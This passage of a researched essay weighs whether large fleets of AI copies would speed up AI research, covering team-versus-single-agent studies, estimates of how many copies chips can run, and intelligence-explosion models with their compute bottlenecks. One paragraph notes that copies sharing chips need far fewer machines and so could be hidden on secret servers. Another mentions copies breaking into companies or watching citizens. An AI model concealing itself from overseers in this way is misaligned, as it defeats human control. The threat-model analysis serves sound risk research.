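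Teams of agents can seem better than single agents because they use more compute. In 2025 a team of Claude agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research skills, but Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that the team also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Researchers at Stanford gave single agents and teams the same amount of compute, then tested five ways of organising a team, with four models from 2025, on questions that take several steps of reasoning. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the single agent almost always did at least as well.

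The Stanford researchers attribute this to teams losing information whenever one agent passes its work to another, whereas a single agent has access to all of it. Teams did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted much of the text, because the agents could divide up the search for the relevant parts.

The best evidence against the view that teams only save time is a paper that Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. Teams of agents scored higher on some tests than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, Understanding AI reports. On one task, only the team reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

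The two results may not conflict. A question that takes several steps of reasoning fits easily into one agent's context, so a team mostly adds opportunities for misunderstanding. A job that takes days may not fit, and a single agent may lose track of parts of it. AI research is much more like the longer job, so λ might be higher for copies doing it than Ord estimated. But the Microsoft and Berkeley researchers tested only a few examples.

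Large teams can also do worse than small ones. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents play a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to work out the country. A game ends when at least 85% of the agents agree for three rounds in a row or when they reach a step limit, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses.

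Most research does not need 85% of the researchers to agree. If one copy in 10,000 finds a proof, a computer can check it, whatever the other 9,999 believe. The flag game is more relevant to questions that are harder to check, such as whether a new model is safe to release. If the copies split into camps on such a question, their owner would get several confident but incompatible answers.

### How Naam reads the evidence

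Naam ranks these kinds of results by how quickly output grows with input. At the top, twice the input gives more than twice the output. Lower down, output grows as a power of input, and doubling the output takes four times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. Below that are logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score. At the bottom, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last, and the score may stop rising.

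He thinks the clearest data on larger teams belong on the two lowest rungs. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume a rung much closer to the top. In Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. If that held for a thousandfold increase in labour, software would improve about 14,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times at λ = 0.5.

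Naam also points to OpenAI's researchers, who used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This gap doesn't measure λ, because some of those tokens were used for work other than experiments, and the number of experiments also depends on the chips available to run them.

His comparison of test scores with growth models has a more general problem. A score cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten as a team approaches the top, however useful the extra agents are. Suppose ten agents solve 80% of the problems in a test and 100 agents solve 85%. If no one had ever solved the additional 5% before, those solutions might be worth more than everything the first ten agents did. Also, the formula describes the pace of research, and the Opus 5.5 results show that a large team can be much faster even when it ends with the same score.

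There is good evidence for Naam's claim that returns diminish, but less evidence that they diminish as quickly as he suggests. He says he wishes there were more data, and he expects to revise his view as new experiments come in.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest run whose size is public suggests that little is known about what the last few thousand agents contribute. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup.

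Naam reports that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel for 88 hours. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that a blowup can happen in the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and Naam also writes as if the problem is solved. Neither description replaces an independent check like the one the Riemann proof received, so it is safer to treat the result as OpenAI's claim.

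Even if the proof is correct, the run does not show that OpenAI needed 10,000 agents. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried it, because running thousands of agents is expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the model itself, and Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

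Brown has been the public face of OpenAI's work on teams of agents, so he had some reason to talk up their contribution. He played it down instead, which makes his judgement more credible, but it is still a judgement rather than a measurement. OpenAI also gains if people believe its new model is exceptionally good.

Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that one agent would have found the proof eventually. Ord's range for λ gives a rough estimate of how long that would have taken. If λ was 0.5, the 10,000 agents worked 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed about a year. If λ was 0.7, it would have needed about six years. Over the same range, a thousand agents would have taken 12 to 18 days, compared with less than four for the 10,000.

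These figures assume that an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also applies to a different model and a much larger swarm. They also assume that one agent could work on a proof for years without losing track of it, which no one has shown. But they show how Brown could be right about the credit while the swarm still made a large practical difference, since a company would much rather have an answer within a week than wait six years for it.

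### What could make large teams work better

λ is not a constant of nature, and AI companies have only recently begun trying to raise it. Until 2025, developers mostly organised teams of agents by hand. Anthropic's research tool, for instance, had instructions that gave some agents the role of searching and others that of checking citations, and that fixed how many agents to start. Epoch AI predicted that companies would replace such arrangements by training models to decide for themselves how to divide a task, how many copies to use and what to do when two of them clash.

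OpenAI has since done much of this. Brown told interviewers that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching goals together. He called it "a very difficult thing to train", according to Understanding AI. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

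Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design organisations for agents as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing, he says he was wrong and that organising work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do." This matters for Trammell's three cases because, if copies can learn to organise themselves, AI research also improves the tools that let larger fleets work together, and the limit might rise nearly as fast as the fleet grows.

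Wilson Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a swarm of agents that Cursor, a maker of programming software, set to work on building a web browser from scratch. The swarm produced a browser, but it "fell far short of polished software". The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the agent assigned to resolve conflicts between the others' changes caused more delays than it prevented. Better tools can help with such problems even without new training.

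Cursor then rebuilt the system so that some agents only plan and others only write code. Two planners would sometimes build the same thing in different places without knowing it, so Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent settles conflicts, and the agents keep a short guide to surprises for agents that start later. The new swarm reached 1,000 saved changes a second, up from about 1,000 an hour in the old one.

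That is 3,600 times as many changes, but more changes to a program do not necessarily mean more progress. Cursor therefore had both systems write a new version of the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Every arrangement of the new swarm passed all the tests, while the old swarm became tangled in conflicting changes. The experiment is good evidence that poor organisation had been holding the agents back. But the manual specified in advance what each part of the program should do, and Cursor was testing its own product.

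Better organisation would not help much if all the copies had the same idea. Trammell remarks that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins would have. Suppose each promising approach has a 5% chance of working. If a hundred copies each try a different approach, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If the copies come up with only ten approaches between them, the chance falls to 40%, and adding a thousand copies with the same ten ideas would not raise it.

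Anthropic's automated safety researchers had this problem until the company gave each of them a different starting suggestion. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that the NTT and Harvard researchers found that teams of different models did better than teams that used only one. An owner could mix models, or train copies of one model further on different material. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can change a model much more than anyone can change a brain. But copies that think very differently may find it harder to use one another's work, so more variety would not necessarily raise λ.

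Extra copies would not shorten an experiment whose steps have to follow one another. Faster copies would help more, at least where thinking takes up much of the time between steps. OpenAI says its staff used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but with a much faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol they are beginning to fit several rounds into one working day. A team that went from one round a day to four would get through a year's worth of rounds in about three months, which adding copies could not achieve.

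### Whether speed alone would be enough

Supporters of running many copies argue largely that it would save time, so they can accept the sceptics' claim that extra copies do little else. If copies find a cure ten years sooner, the same people survive whether the copies were cleverer than human researchers or only quicker. A limit on how much time copies can save would weaken this argument more than a finding that they only save time.

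Brown does not expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he does not rule out a threefold speed-up. At Ord's values of λ, the formula implies that tripling the pace would take only five to nine times as much research labour. Since a company could run far more copies than that, Brown must expect other things to slow research, such as waiting for experiments to finish. A threefold speed-up would still be a large change, since a company would make a year's progress in four months.

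Understanding AI adds that in AI research, a developer can use the extra speed to build a more capable model sooner, even though the agents running the experiments do not get any smarter. This answers part of Naam's objection, because extra copies of today's model may be unable to solve the hardest problems and yet help to build a model that can.

Still, speed doesn't help when a problem is too hard for the available model. If no copy can think of the idea that a proof needs, a thousand copies working for a year may produce only failed attempts. Brown's division of credit for the Navier–Stokes result fits this. For such problems, a company would do better to use its chips to train a better model than to run more copies of its current one.

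The sceptics' argument is also weaker for work that divides into separate questions. On Naam's own ladder, doubling the input to independent jobs can double the output. With a λ of 0.5, a million copies all studying one disease would make research on it go 1,000 times as fast as one copy would. If they instead studied 10,000 unrelated diseases in groups of 100, research on each would go only ten times as fast, but total progress would be 100 times as great as if they had all studied the same disease. A fleet might therefore do more for medicine as a whole than for a patient waiting for a particular cure.

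The same distinction applies to the dangers. At λ = 0.5, a company would need a hundred times the research labour to make its research go ten times as fast, so it would be harder for a leader to pull far ahead of its competitors. But copies that break into 10,000 different companies, or that each watch one citizen, hardly get in one another's way. A low λ therefore offers little reassurance to someone who fears what many copies could do at once rather than what they might discover.

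## How many copies could be run, and how fast

Estimates of how many AGI copies could run at first range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Most people who make these estimates start with the chips that trained the model, because those chips become available once training ends. They divide the chips' total computing speed by the speed one copy needs.

### Dividing the training chips among copies

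Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips then perform about 5.8×10^19 operations a second.

Generating one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter (each weight the model uses for that token). A model with 10^12 active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^12 operations per token, so the company's chips could generate 29 million tokens a second. That is enough for 2.9 million copies running at 10 tokens a second each, or 290,000 copies at 100 tokens a second.

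The company could run just as many copies of a larger model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model ten times as large, trained on the same text in the same 100 days, would need ten times as many chips. Each copy would also need ten times as much compute to run, so the chips could still run 2.9 million copies. The number of copies would grow only if the company trained on more text.

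In an early estimate, Tom Davidson calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it. He then assumed that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, which gave him 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

A company could also rent chips beyond those it used for training. Copies that could do almost any office job would earn more per chip than most other software, so their owner could outbid other customers. But cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity under long contracts. A company or government that feared theft of its model's weights might also refuse to load them onto other people's machines.

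### How memory limits number and speed

The example would take about 145,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed. That is 20 copies per chip, whereas Epoch AI says each running instance needs a few dozen chips. Both can be right, because a group of chips can load one shared set of weights once and then generate the next token for hundreds of copies together. But each copy also needs memory for its own context.

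Suppose the company arranges its chips in groups of 36. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group has 2,880 gigabytes. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which leaves room for 47 copies if each has a long context that needs 40 gigabytes. The company has about 4,000 groups, so it could run about 190,000 copies instead of 2.9 million.

Memory limits speed as well. For each new token, the chips must reread the weights and every copy's context. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so each of the 47 copies can write at most 42 tokens a second. With fewer copies in a group, the chips have less to read and each copy runs faster.

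| Copies per group | Tokens a second, per copy | Copies in the fleet | Tokens a second, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 42 | 190,000 | 8 million |
| 10 | 86 | 40,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 | 116 | 4,000 | 0.5 million |

Running one copy per group of chips instead of 47 speeds up each copy by a factor of less than three and cuts the fleet's total output by 94%. Larger groups or chips with faster memory would allow higher speeds, but running fewer copies to make each one faster would still reduce total output.

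Amodei expects clusters in about 2027 to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, the top of that range is 1,000 tokens a second. The groups in the example could not reach that speed even if each ran only one copy.

Sharing weights would also make the copies easier to hide. A thousand copies would need 36,000 chips if each had its own group of chips, but only about 800 if 47 copies shared each group. People would be much less likely to notice the smaller purchase, so Karnofsky's hidden servers are more plausible than they would be if every copy needed its own group.

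### How much work one copy does

Davidson guessed that people think at ten tokens a second, a deliberately generous figure meant to cover everything a person writes, says and thinks. Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens a minute, or about 1.7 a second. At that rate, the 29 million tokens a second in the simple calculation would match the thinking of 17 million people instead of 2.9 million.

Tokens would be a poor measure of work even if everyone agreed on the pace of human thought. A chemist can study a molecule for an hour without putting a thought into words. A model can draft a ten-page report in a few minutes, then write 50,000 tokens of failed attempts to fix a bug that an experienced programmer would spot at once. A better measure is how much compute a copy needs to finish a job as well as a person would. This varies by job, so the same copies might do the work of ten million translators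 but only ten thousand mathematicians.

Long reasoning can use up most of a fleet's capacity. Suppose a copy needs ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same research. The 8 million tokens a second in the first row of the table would then match 80,000 researchers thinking at 10 tokens a second, or 40,000 if the company kept half its chips for experiments. However, copies can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so the fleet would do the work of about 170,000 full-time researchers.

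The first AGI would probably cost far more to run than this, because a company that wants to be first will probably use extra inference to make up for a weaker model instead of waiting to train a better one.

Suppose the company reached AGI with a tenth of the training compute and made up for it with more inference, at Epoch AI's rough rate of exchange. Each copy would need ten times as much compute for the same work, and the company would have a tenth of the chips. Its copies together would therefore do a hundredth as much work, equivalent to 1,700 full-time researchers in the example instead of 170,000. That would be a large addition to any laboratory, but far smaller than a country of geniuses.

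A small initial number of copies might grow, because one of their first jobs could be to reduce the compute each copy needs. A system that used so much compute would probably have some inefficiencies that were easy to fix. But 1,700 extra researchers might not find them much sooner than the company's existing staff, who would also be looking for them.

### Why the published estimates differ

Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies is high mainly because he assumes a training run of 10^30 operations, 2,000 times as large as the one in the example. He also assumes that running a copy takes 10^14 operations a second. As he notes on Cold Takes, that is about a tenth of the central estimate in his source, Ajeya Cotra's comparison of AI systems with biological brains. With her central estimate, he would have got 30 million copies.

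He also spreads the training compute over a whole year. Under his assumptions, a company that trained its model in 100 days could run more than a billion copies at once on the same chips.

Other comparisons with the brain give far fewer copies. Joe Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that, with the right software, 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what a human brain does. If each copy needed that many, the chips in the example could run only 58,000 copies.

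Aschenbrenner expected a fleet equal to perhaps 100 million people, running at more than ten times human speed soon afterwards. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost per token constant as models improved. At 100 tokens a minute each, 100 million people would write about 170 million tokens a second. That is only six times the simple total in the example, though his headcount is 35 times as large. Most of the difference in headcount arises because he counts fewer tokens a minute as one person.

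The fictional company in *AI 2027* has a cluster equivalent to 2.5 million H100s. By the simple calculation, it could run 50 million copies of the model in the example, or about 3.3 million if each copy needed 40 gigabytes for its context.

The cost of running a copy helps show which kind of estimate is more realistic. The cluster in the scenario cost $100 billion, or $40,000 per chip, which comes to about 90 cents per chip per hour over five years of constant use. A copy would cost less than five cents an hour with 20 copies on each chip, or about 70 cents an hour with the memory limit.

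The copies in Anthropic's safety experiments cost more than those in the example. They cost about $4 an hour in August and $22.50 an hour in April, the latter calculated from the totals in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Electricity, experiments and profit may account for some of the difference, and the real model may be larger. Even so, the simple calculation looks far too optimistic for copies doing research today. At $4 an hour, a million copies would cost $35 billion a year.

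### The fleets that companies already run

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. That is at least three times as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

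If 30,000 agents run around the clock, they put in as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks, but they probably do much less work than that many people would. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the total was exactly a billion and these agents made all of them, each agent averaged one about every 80 seconds. The agents may have spent some of that time reasoning and some waiting for programs to finish.

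Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) counted hours instead of agents in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the company's research organisations. Agents had begun working more hours than employees only in March.

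In interactive sessions, Claude spends around 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. If the six hours include that waiting, they contain little more than one hour of work.

More chips would not help much here, because the employees are already short of time. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Some now build tools to track the agents instead. An AGI that needed less direction would spend less time waiting, so the same number of copies could do several times as much work.

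### How quickly a fleet could grow

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. They multiply three trends:

- A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year.
- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times each year.
- Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year.

Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 each year, or roughly ten. If the trends lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. For every copy a company can run today, it could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

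If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still multiply the number of copies by about 4.5 each year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to four, and so estimate that the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year. Over a decade, the fivefold yearly growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario gives about a thousandth as much as tenfold yearly growth.

At these rates, the fleet would not stay small for long, even if the first AGI were expensive to run. A fleet that did the work of 1,700 researchers would do the work of about 110,000 after three years of growing fourfold a year, or 1.7 million after three years of growing tenfold a year, even if the model became no more capable.

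Each of the three trends is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms may now be improving sixfold each year, which would raise the total to more than twentyfold. But the number of copies could grow more slowly, because a company may use much of its new compute for research or simulations instead of running copies.

Newer models may also need more compute to run. If a company replaced its model every year, and each new model needed ten times as much effective compute per copy as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would only keep the number of copies the same.

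## Whether progress would keep accelerating without more computing power

Two of the three trends behind that growth depend on better chips or more spending on them. The third, better software, might be enough by itself to set off an intelligence explosion. Copies doing AI research would improve the algorithms, training data and tools around the model. The same chips could then run more copies, or better ones, and those would improve the software again.

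A loop like this could run quickly, because a company can use better software almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if copies did all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply their number by a hundred within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether progress would also keep accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

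### When the loop speeds up

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. The easiest improvements have now been made, so the next doubling takes more papers.

If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. The number of copies keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

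If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. In theory, progress would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would slow it down before then. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The formula for the pace of research gives the general condition. Let A be the level of software, measured so that doubling A doubles the research labour the same chips can supply. If copies do all the research, the number of researchers S is then kA, where k is a constant, and

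growth in software = α · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = α · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, its growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and continues at a steady percentage rate if the two are equal. Economists often combine λ and β into one number, r = λ/β, which is how many times the software doubles each time the total research effort doubles. An explosion is possible only if r is above 1.

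MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, give an r of about 0.3, far below this threshold. If researchers grew only in step with technology, each doubling of technology would take about three times as long as the last. Their case for a century of progress in a decade does not depend on meeting the threshold, because in their conservative scenario AI research effort grows fivefold a year anyway.

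### Why AI software might pass

AI software has improved much faster than technology in general. When a field improves at a steady rate, its extra researchers only offset the increasing difficulty of its problems, so r is roughly the software's rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28% a year across many kinds of algorithm, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though they warn that the comparison is very rough.

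They also collect more careful estimates by Epoch AI for particular kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used in planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

The figure for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI. However, it measures efficiency in training a model, and the number of copies depends on how efficiently the model runs. Eth and Davidson think these estimates leave out a lot of progress, such as better tools and models that can do entirely new things. After allowing for that, they put r at about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

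They accept that r must eventually fall, but see no reason for it to fall just as AI systems reach human level. They roughly estimate that a human brain does 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest training runs in early 2025 already used close to a hundred times as many. If brains can learn with so little computing, developers probably have a lot of room to make training more efficient.

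Progress could be dramatic for a while even if it later fizzled out. Suppose software becomes twice as good in the first month after copies take over the research. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. With an r of 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. People would have very little time to prepare in either case, so a society that could cope only with today's pace should worry even if r is well below 1.

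### What the 2026 estimate assumes

Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, take their values of r (1.2 to 1.9) from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill of three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed it.

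The calculation is not independent support for Eth and Davidson, because both are among its authors. Only one of the three ranges behind the estimate lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves write that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

Ramez Naam objects that the calculation makes extra researchers implausibly productive. By his figure, each doubling of research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. This is 2^1.40, because the calculation uses a λ of 1.40, the average of the three areas. Most economists do not let λ exceed 1, because a higher value would mean researchers get more productive the more of them work at once.

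The effect of a smaller λ depends on β, which averages 1.01 in the same data. If β stays there and λ is 0.6, the middle of Toby Ord's range for swarms, r falls to about 0.6 and progress slows down. But we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth rates better than we can estimate either number alone, so a smaller λ would suggest a smaller β too. If the ratio stays the same and λ is 0.6, progress still becomes ten times faster, but this takes about three years instead of one and a half.

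Naam's criticism therefore weakens the forecast of how fast an explosion would be more than the claim that one is possible. The criticism would be more serious if λ were lower for very large fleets than it was for human researchers, as Trammell suspects, because ideas would be just as hard to find as before and so β would not fall to compensate.

### More copies and better copies

All these calculations assume that doubling the number of copies has the same effect as making each copy twice as good. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Tadepalli points out the odd consequence that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

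Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. He finds that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the copies finish their own tasks quickly but then have to wait for people to do the rest, and if only capability improves, the same copies have to cover more and more tasks.

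He estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

The return for efficiency is much closer to 1, and a return below 1 would rule out an explosion in his model, however quickly capability improved. He estimates that models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which gives a return of 1.07.

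To allow for errors in the data, he ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He stresses that this figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, which is the more reliable finding.

One of his sources puts efficiency gains at 3.2-fold a year. Another attributes most past gains to changes that work well only in very large models, and finds that all other changes combined made models just 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that is right, much of what looks like software progress came from having more chips, and it would slow down once the number of chips stopped growing.

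Tadepalli's result is already close to even without counting the compute that researchers need for experiments. The most common objection to an explosion is that the copies would run out of this compute and be unable to test their ideas. Tadepalli also leaves out the possibility that copies would choose research directions better than any person could, except as a gain in efficiency.

### Whether experiments would hold the copies back

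AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. If the number of copies grew a thousandfold but the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, the copies might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this would slow them depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing compute, which is called substitutability, or σ.

Suppose thinking and compute count equally in research, and the compute for experiments stays fixed. The standard formula gives these increases in effective research effort:

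| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research output, however much effort the AGI copies add. There is no such limit if σ is above 1, so enough copies can make up for the lack of additional chips.

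Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the feedback condition. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that λ exceed β. If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AGI copies.

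If σ is exactly 1, the condition is that λ times the share of thinking in research exceeds β. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed a share of 70% for research in general. With that share and the average values that Chan and colleagues use, the product is 0.98 and β is 1.01, so even this middle case would turn their explosion into a very gradual slowdown.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee. This suggests that one can replace the other, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

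Whitfill and Wu also tried a second model, which counts experiments close to the size of the company's best model instead of raw compute. The best models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though compute was getting cheaper. Companies still kept shifting their spending from staff to compute, as they would if researchers could not do without large experiments. This model estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

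The data are too weak to show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute went to research. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, so they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

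The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow with the best models. Suppose a company can run 1,000 small experiments a month, and its software then becomes ten times as efficient. If experiments of the same kind are still useful, it can now run 10,000 a month. But if it uses the better software to build a much more capable model, and can learn about that model only from correspondingly larger experiments, it can still run only 1,000.

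Eth and Davidson think researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AGI copies could also remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and compare its results with those of the company's other experiments. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher told Forethought that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

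### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had joined their company, making research labour 900 times as great. The interviewees thought AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main obstacle.

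The most cautious researcher expected ten years' worth of progress to take four or five years, while the most optimistic expected 60 years' worth to take three. Another expected the first three years' worth to come ten times as fast as usual but ten years' worth to take three or four years, which seems to imply that progress would slow down again after the initial burst.

The researchers disagreed most about small experiments. The cautious researcher thought using them wherever possible would make experimental work 5% faster, while the optimistic one thought it would make the work ten times as fast. The same question separates Whitfill and Wu's two models, and people with experience inside the companies could not settle it either.

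If 900 times the labour makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, the exponent on labour is between 0.1 and 0.44, below Ord's range for swarms. The exponent would probably be lower still without new chips, since the interviewers told the researchers to assume that compute would keep growing as usual and that the copies would not use any of it. But the interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and the five researchers, whom the interviewers already knew, are not a representative sample.

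### The time each round takes

Even with enough chips for experiments, the copies would have to wait for new models to finish training. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that this delay decisively affects an intelligence explosion, and that most economic models omit it. He finds that growth can keep accelerating without approaching infinity at a fixed date.

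In the example with the papers, suppose each doubling also requires a month of training before any copy can use the improvement. The first doublings take 3 months, 2.5 months and a little over 2, and later ones approach one month. At that limit, software would improve about 4,000-fold a year. If training took three months, the limit would be 16-fold a year, which is about as fast as Eth and Davidson think AI software was already improving in early 2025.

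A company could avoid part of this delay by combining several doublings in each new model, or by continuing to improve a finished model through shorter rounds of additional training. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, as long as the company did not use the savings to train bigger models. Nobody has good evidence on how much these methods could reduce the delay.

### What the laboratories have measured

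The laboratories have the best data on whether the feedback loop is getting stronger, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

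Anthropic got the 26% figure by dividing its work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and having its own models rate how far each was automated. Tadepalli notes that the company has not published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check them.

Even if the 26% figure is right, it implies a modest speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people shifted their time to the rest, research would go about 35% faster. Automating half the work would double the pace, and automating 95% would make it 20 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as automation neared completion, so a small speed-up now is weak evidence of what would happen after full automation.

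Naam points out that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with helping to maintain its current pace, which suggests that some of the extra labour only offsets the growing difficulty of research. The evidence that led Christiano to think AI progress had roughly doubled its pace within a year suggests instead that progress is accelerating. But companies were also adding chips and staff during that time, so a faster pace would not prove that the software loop caused it.

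OpenAI's tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while its experiments rose 1.6-fold, which may be a sign of a bottleneck. If a shortage of chips limited the number of experiments, the gap would suggest a low σ. But the researchers may have used the extra tokens to design better experiments instead of more of them, which a count would not show. Both figures also come from OpenAI itself.

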